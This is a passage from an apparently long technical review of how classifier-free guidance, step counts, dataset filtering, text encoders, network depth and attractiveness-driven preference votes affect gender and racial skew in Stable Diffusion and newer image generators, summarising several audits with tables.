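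Kim and colleagues ran a similar test in which digits stood for occupations and red or green for gender. The share of red in the training data ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the digit. At guidance scale 1, the model's shares were within about 2 percentage points of those in the data. They moved further from the data as guidance rose, and about two thirds of that change occurred between the two lowest scales tested. The team then steered one model with a separate classifier instead of a blank prompt. When they kept the same model but used a classifier trained on reversed colours, the shares moved in the opposite direction.

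### Gender at five guidance scales

Kim and colleagues also counted men and women in images from SD 1.5, SD 3 Medium and FLUX.2 [klein] 9B Base, a later model from Black Forest Labs. They tested 33 occupations at five guidance scales per model, generating 100 images per combination with each of three seeds. They used CLIP to label gender and discarded images without a detected person or a confident label.

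The comparison of low and high guidance covers 25 of the occupations, each under four prompt wordings, for 100 combinations of job and wording. The table shows how often the majority gender in the US workforce gained a larger share of the images.

| | SD 3 Medium | FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of guidance scales | 1.5 to 7.5 | 1 to 5 |
| Majority-male jobs: men gained | 75.0% | 96.2% |
| Average gain for men where they gained | 8.4 points | 18.2 points |
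| Majority-female jobs: women gained | 70.8% | 39.6% |
| Average gain for women where they gained | 5.2 points | 13.1 points |

In SD 3, more guidance shifted the images towards the gender that holds most of the jobs in an occupation in about three quarters of the combinations. In FLUX.2, it shifted them towards men in nearly all majority-male jobs, but towards women in fewer than half of majority-female jobs. A shift towards the workforce majority can also bring the images closer to an even split, for example when a model draws mostly women in a job held mostly by men. Kim and colleagues found several occupations in which guidance made the images more balanced.

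They attribute the stronger pull towards men to the blank prompt. When they plotted the female share at high guidance against the share at low guidance, the fitted curve showed no change at 61% women for SD 3 and 63% for FLUX.2. Higher guidance tended to reduce the female share for jobs below that point and increase it for jobs above. In the idealised formula, the point of no change equals the background, which is the female share with a blank prompt, so both models would seem to draw mostly women without a prompt. With a background of 61%, a job with 55% women at scale 1 would have 37% at scale 4.

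The crossing point is only an indirect estimate of the background. In the test with coloured digits, the crossing point was 45%, while the true background was 50%. Kim and colleagues also tested the explanation by shifting the encoded blank prompt towards "male". This moved the crossing points to 52% and 50% and made the pull more even between men and women. The weights were the same, so the blank prompt clearly contributed.

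It is not known why the newer models lean towards women without a prompt. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers may have rebalanced the data or the training objective, but neither developer has published enough to check this. If so, an attempt to include more women could lead to fewer women in images of many jobs when users raise the guidance scale. SD 1.5's pattern is less regular, and its crossing point is on the male side of 50%.

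The same mechanism may help explain why small changes in wording have large effects. Kim and colleagues found jobs for which two neutral wordings start on opposite sides of the crossing point. Guidance then pushes their results further apart. Gupta and Brown's index of prompt sensitivity was highest for SD 3, and strong guidance could be part of the reason.

Guidance scale had no consistent effect on racial mix either. In SD 3, raising the guidance scale increased the largest group's share for "author" but reduced that share for "singer" and "scientist". For "photographer", the shares of two groups grew. On average, racial mix differed by 20 percentage points between the two guidance scales with the most different mixes, measured as the total share that moved between four groups.

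Bochernitsan and colleagues varied the guidance scale of FLUX.1-dev for the prompt "The face of a nurse", and their results do not fit a steady rise in skew with guidance scale. Among the settings on their Pareto front, the rarer gender appeared in none of 100 images at a scale of 2, about 4 at 7 and about 1 at 8. These small differences could be chance, and the front leaves out most of the settings they tested.

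### Less skew at the same quality

Kim and colleagues developed StayFair to reduce the effect of guidance. It adjusts the blank prompt separately for each occupation, without changing the model's weights. The table shows how far the share of women is from 50% at the worst of the five guidance scales, averaged over the 33 occupations. It also shows the PickScore, which predicts human preference.

| Model | Worst distance, standard guidance | Worst distance, StayFair | PickScore, standard / StayFair |
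|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 32.5 | 30.8 | 19.99 / 19.96 |
| SD 3 Medium | 43.0 | 36.6 | 20.29 / 20.23 |
| FLUX.2 | 44.3 | 36.0 | 21.15 / 21.18 |

In SD 3 and FLUX.2, skew fell by 6 to 8 points, while scores for predicted preference and agreement with the prompt barely changed. Much of the skew that comes with guidance is therefore unnecessary for producing a better picture. All three models remained far from balanced, though, because the adjustment does not remove the skew they have without guidance.

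At standard guidance, Kim and colleagues found SD 3 about 10 points more skewed than SD 1.5, whereas Gupta and Brown found almost the same stereotype score for both. Kim and colleagues' labels are probably better, because DeepFace tends to label women as men, which makes jobs that are almost entirely female look more balanced than they are. However, Kim and colleagues ran SD 3 at 512 by 512 pixels, below its native size, and tested the two releases over different ranges of guidance.

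With StayFair, the gap between the two releases shrinks from 10.5 points to 5.8. This suggests that nearly half of the gap comes from how guidance acts on each model, so the weights and training data could directly explain only part of the increase.

Skew and quality may level off at similar guidance scales. Astolfi and colleagues found that prompt consistency improved most between scales of 1.01 and 3, and that realism mostly stopped improving above 7.5. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of SD 1.5 for gender balance, using randomly chosen scales, and then tested it. Its average distance from an even split rose from 13.1 points at a scale of 2.5 to 17.7 at 7.5, and was 17.4 at 12.5. This fits the claim that better pictures come with more skew, although a model retrained for balance may not behave like the original.

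Very high guidance scales can make images worse without improving demographic balance. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) describes oversaturated colours as a common side effect of guidance. Astolfi and colleagues found that too much guidance reduced realism in SD 1.5 and SD 2.1, but not in SDXL.

### More steps, fewer female lawyers

The number of denoising steps separates quality from skew more clearly. Roos and colleagues prompted the 512-pixel version of SD 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied only the number of steps, from 6 to 250. The share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so women appeared about a quarter as often. With 5,990 images at 6 steps and 673 at 250, the difference in the share of men is far too large to be due to chance.

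As the number of steps increased, the pictures' HPSv2 preference score rose at first but soon levelled off, while the share of men kept rising. If higher fidelity caused the skew, the two should have levelled off together. The number of steps more likely affects each separately. However, HPSv2 could be missing small improvements, and the result comes from one prompt in one model that was already close to the maximum skew.

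Image quality can also improve without the bias growing, as it did when Roos and colleagues increased the number of timesteps in a standard DDPM trained on the biased faces. This is weaker evidence than the result for lawyers, because the training data left almost no room for the bias to grow.

More steps might mean fewer women because, as Roos and colleagues suggest, a sampler with few steps makes numerical errors early on, which push some images away from the most common path and towards rarer results. Later steps then repair the picture. In their digit model, the background colour was recognisable while the image was still very noisy, and the last part of the process only refined details. Extra noise in that last part hardly affected the mix of colours. If gender is also settled early, the final steps could sharpen a face without changing its apparent gender, but they did not test this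 timing on images of people.

The step count varies between audits. Kim and colleagues used 30 steps for SD 1.5 and 28 for the other two models, while Astolfi and colleagues used 50 for the Stable Diffusion models. (Models distilled to work in very few steps are a different case, because their developers have changed the weights.)

### Keeping only the best images

Users often generate several pictures and keep the one they like most. Astolfi and colleagues imitated this by filtering images by CLIPScore. As they kept a smaller share of the images, the remaining ones matched the prompt better and were more realistic, but varied less. These effects were smaller than those of guidance, and prompt consistency improved faster than realism.

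They did not count men and women, but the filter's effect on the gender mix can be calculated by multiplying each group's share by the fraction of its images that pass, then rescaling the results. Suppose 70% of a model's engineers are men, and 12% of the images of men pass but only 5% of those of women. Men then make up about 85% of the engineers that remain. If both groups pass equally often, the filter improves the images without changing the gender mix. CLIPScore could easily favour the gender that CLIP associates with the job.

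### Equal settings are not equal conditions

Using the same guidance scale for every model, as Gupta and Brown did with 7.5, may not make a comparison fair, because the same number has a different effect in each model. According to Kim and colleagues, the default is 7.5 for SD 1.5, 7.0 for SD 3 and 4.0 for FLUX.2. The background also differs, so the same scale can shift images of the same job towards men in one release and towards women in another. Astolfi and colleagues found that guidance improved prompt consistency most in SDXL.

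Running each model at its default avoids some of this and shows what most users get, but the result then reflects the developer's choice of default as well as the weights. Kim and colleagues found a related problem in two versions of SD 1.5 that researchers had retrained for balance at a guidance scale of 7.5. When the scale changed, the female share for a typical job varied by 13 percentage points in one version and 19 in the other.

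Astolfi and colleagues tested models at many settings to measure variety, and Bochernitsan and colleagues propose doing the same for fairness. Testing each release this way would show which one is more skewed at the same level of quality.

It is hard to tell how much the choice of setting matters. In SD 3, a typical job's female share varied by 9.9 points over the five scales. Chance could account for up to about 7 of those points if the images at each scale were independent, and for less if seeds were reused. At its worst scale, a typical SD 3 job was 3.4 points further from an even split than it was on average over all five. That gap is about as large as the rise in stereotype score from SD 1.5 to SDXL in Gupta and Brown's test.

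The effect in SDXL is unknown. Kim and colleagues did not include SDXL, and Bochernitsan and colleagues tested the unmodified model only at its default settings. The extra skew that Gupta and Brown found in SDXL at a guidance scale of 7.5 could therefore come from the model's weights, a stronger response to guidance, or both.

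## Training data and text encoders as explanations

Guidance mostly acts on associations that a model has already learned. Those associations come from the training images and captions, and from the text encoder, which other developers trained on their own image-caption pairs. Both the data and the encoders changed with SD 2.1 and again with SDXL. There is good evidence that training data influences who appears in the pictures, but outsiders can't check this influence for SDXL. The evidence on encoders is weaker.

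### Who appears in LAION

LAION's creators collected links to web images and the descriptions that websites attach to them. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labelled the people in an earlier LAION collection of about 400 million image-text pairs. Software found some 200 million people who appeared large enough in the images to classify. The paper labelled about 42% as men, 35% as women, and the rest as unclear or mixed.

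They then tested how well the data predicts Stable Diffusion's output. They took more than 2,000 words for social roles and traits, such as "sailor" and "client", and calculated the share of women in the images whose captions contained each word. They also generated 100 images per word with each of SD 1.1 and SD 1.4. A straight-line fit from the share of women in the data accounted for about 64% of the variation in that share among the generated images.

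That result shows that roles with few women in the training data tend to have few women in the output. The two shares may still differ, because a model that exaggerated every imbalance by half could fit a straight line just as well. The 64% figure applies to differences between roles within one release, not to changes between releases.

People labelled Middle Eastern also appeared in the data with crime-related words about three times as often as expected from their overall share, and Black people about one and a half times as often. This is consistent with Stable Diffusion's pictures of "terrorists" and "thugs". However, the team's attempt to predict racial skew from the data was inconclusive because too few captions paired the words with people who were not white.

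LAION's creators had already removed pairs in which the text did not seem to match the image. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) tested this kind of filter, which uses CLIP to score the match, on a similar web collection. The filter removed captions with LGBTQ+ terms more often than captions naming other groups. Captions containing "person" were more likely to pass if they also contained words related to men, which could teach a model that a person is usually a man. But SD 1.5 and 2.1 both used LAION data, so this first filter is unlikely to explain a difference between them.

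### Filtering out sexual content

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes the clearest experiment on filtering. OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the full dataset and the other on a version without the images that classifiers had flagged as sexual or violent. For the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on the full dataset produced more images of men than women, while the model trained on the filtered version produced almost only men.

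OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that the filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% but that of "man" by only 6%. The company suggested that the dataset may show women in sexualised contexts more often and that the classifiers may be biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* later repeated both explanations. The team had also set the filters to remove anything doubtful, so most of the images the filters removed broke no rules.

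The average loss looks too small to explain the result for CEOs. If a dataset mentioned women and men equally often, losing 14% of the mentions of women and 6% of the mentions of men would reduce women's share only from 50% to about 48%. Guidance would not magnify a loss spread evenly across the dataset, because the background share of women would fall in the same proportion. The filters may have removed far more women from business pictures than from the dataset as a whole. OpenAI gives no separate figures for business pictures and no counts for the CEO images from the two models.

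The company largely corrected the imbalance without restoring the removed images. It trained a classifier to estimate the probability p that an image came from the unfiltered set, then multiplied the image's weight in training by p / (1 − p). An image with a p of 0.8 therefore counted four times. After this correction, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" changed by no more than about 1%, and the model behaved much more like one trained on the unfiltered set. Developers can therefore filter a dataset and still correct most of the resulting demographic shift.

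Stability AI used a similarly strict filter for SD 2.0, so going by OpenAI's result, the version 2 models should draw fewer women than SD 1.x. Luccioni and colleagues found about 5 percentage points fewer women in SD 2 than in SD 1.4, but Gupta and Brown found no change between SD 1.5 and SD 2.1. Wu, Shen and colleagues found that the share of male CEOs fell from 98% to 91%, the opposite of what OpenAI saw, although a change that small could be chance.

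Comparing SD 2.0 with SD 2.1 comes closer to isolating the filter's effect, because SD 2.1 loosened the filter and changed little else. *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, by Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, measured how much more the images for "person" resemble those for "man" than those for "woman" in both releases. From SD 2.0 to SD 2.1, this gap narrowed slightly when measured with CLIP but widened from 0.036 to 0.039 with DINO, a network trained on images without captions. The paper also compared which objects appeared in the images for five sets of prompts, and the gap grew in three sets and shrank in two. The looser filter therefore had no consistent effect. However, the extra training may have been too short to undo what the model had learned from the strictly filtered data, and the tests did not count the men and women in the images.

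### Filtering by aesthetic score

The aesthetic scores that Stable Diffusion's developers used to select images came from the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, examined about 1.2 billion images with English captions and a score of at least 4.5. They compared the captions of the roughly 625,000 images that scored 6.5 or more with the rest, using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

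PMI = log [ P(word and high score) / (P(word) · P(high score)) ]

A positive value means a word appears among the high-scoring images more often than chance would predict. "Woman" or "women" had the highest value of all the identity terms and appeared in 15,706 high-scoring captions. Words for men and LGBTQ+ people appeared less often than expected, with "gay" in 102 captions and "transgender" in 9. The team traced the predictor's training ratings mainly to English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts.

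This result does not describe the filters that the developers used, which had cut-offs of 5 for SD 1.5 and 4.5 for SD 2.x. The audit started with images that had already scored at least 4.5, so it can't show who appeared in the images excluded for scoring lower.

It is also unclear why images captioned with "woman" score higher. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) edited facial attributes by varying amounts and found no clear pattern in which edits changed the predictor's score. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) also changed attributes within single images and found that the predictor penalised changes to the pixels rather than particular groups. The predictor may therefore give higher scores to the kinds of photographs in which women often appear, such as professional portraits, rather than to women's faces as such.

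A filter that keeps more pictures of women could raise their overall share while lowering their share in many jobs, if most of those pictures are portraits and few show women at work. A larger overall share could also raise the background share that guidance pushes away from. Kim and colleagues found signs of such a background in SD 3, whose developers had removed images with low aesthetic scores. No one has tested whether the filtering and the background are linked.

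One comparison suggests that training on the aesthetic subset had little effect by itself. SD 1.4 and SD 1.5 share an architecture and a text encoder, but the developers trained SD 1.5 on that subset for longer. The published version of *The Bias Amplification Paradox* (Seshadri et al.) lists the share of women for 62 occupations and four prompt wordings. On average, the share is only 0.5 percentage points higher in SD 1.5 than in SD 1.4, though for individual wordings the difference ranges from 4 points lower to 3 points higher. SD 1.4 had also trained on the aesthetic subset, so an effect that appeared early in training would not show up in this comparison.

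### The amplification paradox

If a model learns to imitate its training data, it should not exaggerate the imbalances in that data. Seshadri and colleagues investigated why Stable Diffusion seemed to do so. For each occupation, they took 500 random training images whose captions mentioned it, and generated 500 images for each prompt wording. They used CLIP to label gender and kept only images with a single face and a confident label. They defined amplification as

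amplification = |female % in generated images − 50| − |female % in training images − 50|

A positive value means the generated images are further from an even split than the training images. The average for SD 1.4 was 12.57 percentage points.

This comparison is misleading because nearly 60% of the captions indicated gender through a noun, a pronoun or a first name, while the test prompts never did. Captions also indicated gender more often when it was unusual for the job. For mechanics, 68% of the captions for women indicated gender, compared with 30% of those for men.

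The paper illustrates the effect with engineers. Women make up 25% of the training images overall, but 40% of those whose captions indicate a gender and 10% of the rest. A prompt for "an engineer" resembles the captions that don't indicate one, so 10% is the fairer baseline, and the model's 10% matches it. (The full tables differ somewhat from this example. They put women at 20.6% of the training images and between 0% and 10.6% of SD 1.5's images, depending on the wording.)

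Captions and prompts differ in other ways too. "President" in a caption often means the head of a company or club, while the model draws a head of state. To reduce such differences, Seshadri and colleagues selected the 500 captions most similar to the prompt for each job. The table shows how amplification changes as captions and prompts become more similar.

| Comparison | SD 1.4 | SD 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
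| All captions that mention the job | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Captions that do not indicate a gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Similar captions that do not indicate a gender | 4.35 | 3.59 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 | Not reported |

Matching captions to prompts removes 65% of the apparent amplification in SD 1.4 and 70% in SD 1.5. The method in the last row removes nearly all of it, partly because some captions state the gender, and the model then draws that gender 98% of the time. Amplification is 2.05 points for captions that don't state the gender, which is the more informative figure. Memorisation of the captions does not explain the low values, because paraphrased captions gave almost the same results.

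Some amplification remains. With the prompt "a portrait photo of" a worker, SD 1.5's images are still 7.29 points further from an even gender split than the matched training images. The averages also leave out jobs where the majority gender switches between the data and the output, which do not count as amplification. Women make up 65% of supervisors in the training images but only about 15% in SD 1.5's images, one of the largest departures from the data in the study.

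Even so, the results suggest that a release can become more skewed because its developers changed the images or captions, without the model exaggerating the skew in its training data. Captions could matter even when the images stay the same. In the engineer example, the shares imply that captions indicate gender for 80% of women and 40% of men. SD 3's developers used machine-written captions half the time. If those captions indicated gender for 80% of both women and men, women would make up about 14% of the people whose captions omit gender, up from 10%. Recaptioning would then slightly weaken the stereotype for gender-neutral prompts, though the developers did not test this.

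### What can SDXL's data explain?

Nobody outside Stability AI can repeat Seshadri and colleagues' analysis for SDXL, because the company has not disclosed the model's training images and captions. Wu, Shen and colleagues suggest that some negative stereotypes shifted towards Asian people because new training data about Asia contained such stereotypes. They first describe this as speculation, but later in the same introduction they state as fact that new datasets caused the shift. A second text encoder, different filters or different captions could also have contributed.

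They also guess that Stability AI filtered sexual content from SDXL's data. In their tests with prompts likely to produce unsafe images, an average of 20.9% of SD 1.5's images were unsafe, 14.4% of SD 2.1's and 11.3% of SDXL's. The larger drop came with SD 2.1, and so did most of the increase in gender skew if "cook" is excluded. This would fit a filter that removes women from the data along with sexual images. But there are only two release changes to compare, and the text encoder also changed both times.

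In *The Bias Amplification Paradox*, women make up 35% of the cooks in the LAION images, and SDXL drew only men. If SDXL's training data had a similar mix, its images would be 35 points further from an even split than its data. Training images whose captions don't indicate gender may include fewer women, but probably not so few that 50 generated images would show none. Either SDXL's data contains far fewer female cooks than LAION, or another part of the system made the skew more extreme.

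### Comparing the text encoders

A text encoder could increase skew if it places "a doctor" closer to "a male doctor" than to "a female doctor". The denoising network would then receive a male-leaning embedding from a prompt that names no gender. Seshadri and colleagues could not measure how much CLIP, the encoder in SD 1.4 and SD 1.5, contributes to skew because OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data.

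SD 2.x uses OpenCLIP ViT-H instead. The encoder of that name in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) was trained on LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B. The associations in LAION may therefore enter SD 2.x through both the encoder and the denoising network.

Audits disagree on whether OpenCLIP is more skewed than the original CLIP. Girrbach and colleagues cite one by Al Sahili and others that found stronger gender and racial skew in OpenCLIP. *Balancing the Picture* (2023) found almost no difference when it searched for images using captions without gender words and measured how far the gender mix of the top results departed from the expected one. The score was 0.27 for CLIP, 0.26 for OpenCLIP trained on 400 million image-text pairs and 0.27 for OpenCLIP trained on two billion. These models appear to be smaller than the encoders in Stable Diffusion, judging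 by their accuracy at recognising objects.

*Stable Diffusion Exposed* offers a more direct test because it follows each prompt through the generator. Wu, Nakashima and Garcia gave the neutral, masculine and feminine versions of each prompt the same starting noise and measured how similar the neutral version was to each of the other two at each stage. The table gives the results for one set of captions, with similarity to the masculine version first and to the feminine version second.

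| Stage | SD 1.4 (CLIP ViT-L) | SD 2.0 (OpenCLIP ViT-H) | SD 2.1 (OpenCLIP ViT-H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded prompt | 0.931 / 0.909 | 0.982 / 0.980 | 0.982 / 0.980 |
| Finished latent | 0.798 / 0.770 | 0.790 / 0.767 | 0.782 / 0.755 |
| Picture, compared with DINO | 0.576 / 0.543 | 0.581 / 0.545 | 0.566 / 0.527 |

The neutral version is closer to the masculine one at every stage in all three releases. The paper concludes that the bias starts in the encoded text and carries through to the picture.

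Their own figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation. From SD 1.4 to SD 2.0, the gap in the encoded prompts shrank from 0.022 to 0.002, while the gap in the pictures stayed about the same. The raw gaps aren't directly comparable, because OpenCLIP's encodings of these prompts are all very similar. But the relative gap shrank too. The neutral prompt was 32% further from the feminine version than from the masculine one in SD 1.4's CLIP encoder, but only about 11% further in SD 2.0's OpenCLIP. If the encoder determined the gender balance of the pictures, they should have become more balanced. The denoising network must have learned much of the association between "person" and men from its own training images.

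The test of newer generators by Park and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Removing the system prompt weakened the gender associations in the encoded text but barely changed the pictures, so reducing the gap in the text encoding does not guarantee more balanced pictures.

SDXL combines the text encoder from SD 1.5 with a larger OpenCLIP model. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* did not include SDXL, so how this pair of encoders treats neutral prompts is an open question. Researchers could test this by blanking out one encoder at a time, keeping the seeds fixed and counting the men and women in the images.

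### Where newer generators add gender

The text encoder's effect is harder to separate from the rest of the model in SD 3 and FLUX.1-dev, because their transformers process text and image together. SDXL's denoising network uses the encoded prompt without changing it, while each layer in SD 3 updates both the text and the image representations.

In *FAIRFLOW*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers where these models add gender and race. They generated pairs of images from the same starting noise, using prompts that named the same occupation but different groups, such as a male and a female doctor. Early in generation, they copied the image data from one layer of the second run into the first. If the first image then looked more like the second, that layer was important in showing the difference.

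A few layers had much more influence than the rest: layers 2, 18, 26 and 54 in FLUX.1-dev, and layers 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22 in SD 3. Chen and colleagues also concluded that the earliest of these layers set the rough layout, middle ones bring in the concept from the prompt, and late ones spread it across the picture.

The experiment shows which layers affect gender when the prompt specifies it, but different layers may determine gender when the prompt doesn't. The layers it identifies might also affect other details, such as hair colour or a hat.

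A second experiment used neutral prompts in SD 3. Early in generation, the encoded text of a neutral occupation prompt became closer to the version naming the stereotyped group than to the one naming the opposite group, and it stayed closer. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a feedback loop in which the emerging image makes the encoded text more stereotyped, and the text then reinforces the stereotype in the image. But the layers that process the text could also produce this drift by themselves. Blocking the flow of information from image to text would show which explanation is right.

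Their method for reducing the skew, FairFlow, adds a learned adjustment to the image data at the important layers and does not change the text. They report a more balanced mix in both models. Adjusting the image side can therefore change who appears without changing the text encoder, but this does not prove that the skew began on the image side. They labelled the people with DeepFace, which often mistakes women for men, so their measurements of the gender mix may be inaccurate.

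### Does better prompt understanding sharpen stereotypes?

An encoder that understood prompts perfectly would still have no gender to find in "a photo of an engineer". But it would distinguish engineers from people in general more reliably, which could make the pictures more one-sided. A simple model shows the effect. Suppose that the generator recognises the job in a fraction λ of cases and otherwise draws a person at random from its training data:

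male share = λ · (male share for the job) + (1 − λ) · (male share overall)

Men make up about 55% of the people with a clear gender in LAION-400M. Suppose 90% of engineers in the relevant training images are men, and a generator prompted for an engineer gives weight λ to that 90% and the remaining weight to the overall 55%, with a higher λ representing better understanding of the prompt. A generator with a λ of 0.6 would then draw 76% men, and one with a λ of 0.9 would draw 86.5%. Under these assumptions, better understanding raises the share of men, but never beyond the 90% in the data.

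After the first releases, better text encoders probably had little room to bring images of common jobs closer to the training data, because SD 1.4 already followed its data closely when Seshadri and colleagues used training captions as prompts. A better encoder could still sharpen pictures of rarer jobs that the old one barely recognised, but it could not by itself turn a mixed set of cooks into an all-male one.

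Park and colleagues describe a trade-off in which generators with language models follow prompts better but are also more skewed. Their tests on single generators show that prompt-following and skew can change separately. When a language model rewrote users' prompts for SANA 1.5, its prompt-agreement score rose from 0.275 to 0.308, while its bias score barely changed, from 0.857 to 0.862. FairPro reduced the skew of SANA 1.5 and Qwen-Image with little loss of prompt consistency, whereas a fixed instruction to be fair made both generators slightly more biased.

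Better prompt understanding should help most when users specify who should appear, as when SDXL followed the request for an African man's "fancy" house and earlier releases did not. But in Park and colleagues' tests, adding a trait such as gender or ethnicity to the prompt increased the skew in the traits left unspecified. For example, "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair.

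## Network depth, aesthetic tuning and distillation as explanations

Two models trained on the same pictures and captions can still generate images with different mixes of people. The structure of the denoising network may be one reason. Further training to make the model faster or its pictures more attractive may also change the mix.

### Deeper networks drew more of the majority

In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025) trained small diffusion models that take no text prompt and produce pictures like those in their training data. They gave the models from two to six encoding blocks, the stages in which a U-Net shrinks and summarises its input.

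Their first dataset contained only handwritten sixes and nines, and 90% were sixes. The two-block model generated the digits in almost the same proportions, while deeper models generated fewer nines. The pattern was similar with 80%, 70% and 60% sixes. Deeper models usually have more parameters, so the team also trained a two-block model with about as many parameters as the six-block one. Its results were similar to those of the small two-block model, which suggests that the drop in nines came from depth rather than parameter count.

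They repeated the test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which 58.3% of the people are women. The table gives the share of women among the generated faces and the average LPIPS, which measures how different pairs of images look. A higher LPIPS means more variety.

| Encoding blocks | Women | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.7% | 22.9 |
| 2, enlarged | 59.2% | 23.3 |
| 3 | 60.8% | 23.2 |
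| 4 | 62.8% | 25.7 |
| 5 | 69.6% | 28.0 |
| 6 | 71.2% | 29.1 |

The deepest model exceeded the training data by about 12.8 points. The team generated 10,000 images, and if each percentage is based on that many, sampling error is only about 1 point. But the table gives one result per depth, and two networks of the same design can differ after training from different random weights. The rise is also uneven, with about 60% of it occurring between four and five blocks.

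The deeper models were more skewed, generating fewer men, but their images varied more. The comparison does not include fidelity, so it links skew to depth without showing whether the more skewed models also produced better faces.

### The analogy with nearest neighbours

Hakemi and colleagues explain the result by comparing a diffusion model to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new point by averaging the labels of the closest training examples. In a soft version, every example counts, but closer ones count more:

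w_i = exp(−‖q − x_i‖² / τ) / Σ_j exp(−‖q − x_j‖² / τ)

Here q is the new point, x_i is a training example and w_i is its weight. The nearest example determines the result almost entirely when τ is small, and many examples contribute when it is large.

In the analogy, q is the starting noise and the training images are memories. The team pictures each memory as a valley in a landscape and generation as a path downhill. Deeper networks represent images more abstractly, which supposedly smooths the landscape until neighbouring valleys merge. Generation that ends in a merged valley then produces an image of the class that most of the valley's memories belong to.

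They illustrate this with a grid of blue and yellow cells that they repeatedly shrink by combining blocks of four. A simple version is easy to calculate. If the colours are randomly placed, each block takes its majority colour and a coin toss settles ties, a blue share of p becomes

3p² − 2p³

A share of 60% grows to 65%, 72%, 80% and 90% over four rounds, while an even split stays even.

The result depends on the majority taking the whole block. If a block with three blue cells and one yellow cell produced yellow a quarter of the time, the overall share would stay at 60%. A diffusion model draws samples, so it could preserve a minority in this way. A perfectly trained denoising network also averages over the training images, with weights of essentially the form above and a τ that grows with the noise, yet a model using it reproduces the training proportions exactly. Broad averaging alone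 therefore doesn't create skew. The network must also make errors that favour the majority, and the analogy doesn't explain why deeper networks would make more of them.

The mathematical argument has another gap. Hakemi and colleagues state that a contractive map, which brings points closer together, makes the landscape smoother, but a simple contraction does the opposite. If a map halves every distance, each valley keeps its depth but becomes half as wide, so its curvature quadruples. To smooth the landscape, the map would have to blend neighbouring images, which contraction alone does not guarantee.

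These problems leave the measured trend intact. They do make it harder to predict what a different network, trained on different data, would do.

### Is SDXL deeper in the relevant sense?

SDXL's U-Net has more layers than SD 1.5's but fewer resolution levels. According to Podell and colleagues, the U-Net in the older releases has four levels with one transformer block each. For SDXL, they removed the coarsest level and used 0, 2 and 10 transformer blocks in the other three. At native image size, the coarsest level represents the image at 64 positions in SD 1.5 and 1,024 in SDXL.

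SDXL should be less skewed than SD 1.5 if abstraction comes from shrinking the image in more stages, but it could be more skewed if abstraction comes from stacking more layers. Hakemi and colleagues varied the number of encoding blocks, which in a U-Net normally changes both the number of stages and the number of layers. Their enlarged two-block model rules out the number of parameters as the cause, but it doesn't test the effect of ten transformer blocks at one level.

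Depth also cannot explain the rise in stereotype score before SDXL. SD 1.5 and SD 2.1 have the same arrangement of blocks, yet Gupta and Brown found that most of the rise occurred between those two releases. Wu and colleagues found the same when the prompt for "cook" is left out.

The CelebA test also differs from SDXL in variety. Image variety rose with network depth in that test, but Astolfi and colleagues found that SDXL's images varied less than those of earlier releases. Architecture alone doesn't determine SDXL's variety. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, fine-tuning SDXL on a new set of faces made its images more varied within every race tested.

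Text prompts also complicate the comparison. A model without prompts has one majority group for the whole dataset, whereas the majority in a text-to-image model depends on the prompt and differs between, for example, nurses and pilots. The mechanism might operate separately for each prompt, but the experiments do not test this.

Hakemi and colleagues modified SDXL in a way that could provide a test. As generation went on, they bypassed a growing share of the mid-block, the most abstract part of the U-Net. By the halfway point, they had set half of its weights to zero. People preferred the modified pictures in 85% of comparisons overall and in 79% (±11 points) for pictures of people.

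By the team's theory, less abstraction should reduce skew, so the bypass should give both better images and a fairer demographic mix. That would go against the claim that higher fidelity brings more skew, but the team evaluated only quality and appeal. A direct test of their explanation would be to count the men and women in images generated with and without the bypass, using the same prompts and seeds. So far, the evidence that depth made SDXL more skewed is indirect, and the comparison with SD 2.1 counts against that explanation.

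### Attractive faces win votes

Training on attractive images is a more plausible link between fidelity and skew, because people do not judge a face only by its realism. In the user study in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, 47 participants ranked sets of four faces. The researchers told them that all the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Participants tended to rank the real faces they found more attractive above the other real ones, even when the instructions asked them to judge fidelity. (They rated attractiveness after ranking, so the ranking may have influenced those ratings.)

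The researchers then used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard. Attractive generated faces finished about 124 Elo points above less attractive real photographs, equivalent to a win rate of about 67%. When the real faces were more attractive, they led only narrowly.

These results affect how fidelity is measured. SDXL's clearest advantage over earlier releases is in user votes, and a release can get more votes by generating people who look more attractive but no more realistic. If voters find some groups more attractive than others, the model they prefer may also generate a different demographic mix.

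It is only partly known how far Stability AI tuned each release towards attractive images. Podell and colleagues report no tuning of SDXL on human preferences. Wu and colleagues ran SDXL without its refiner, which was trained only on high-quality images, so the refiner cannot have caused the skew they found. SDXL's undisclosed training set may also have been filtered to favour attractive images, but no published count isolates the effect of such a filter.

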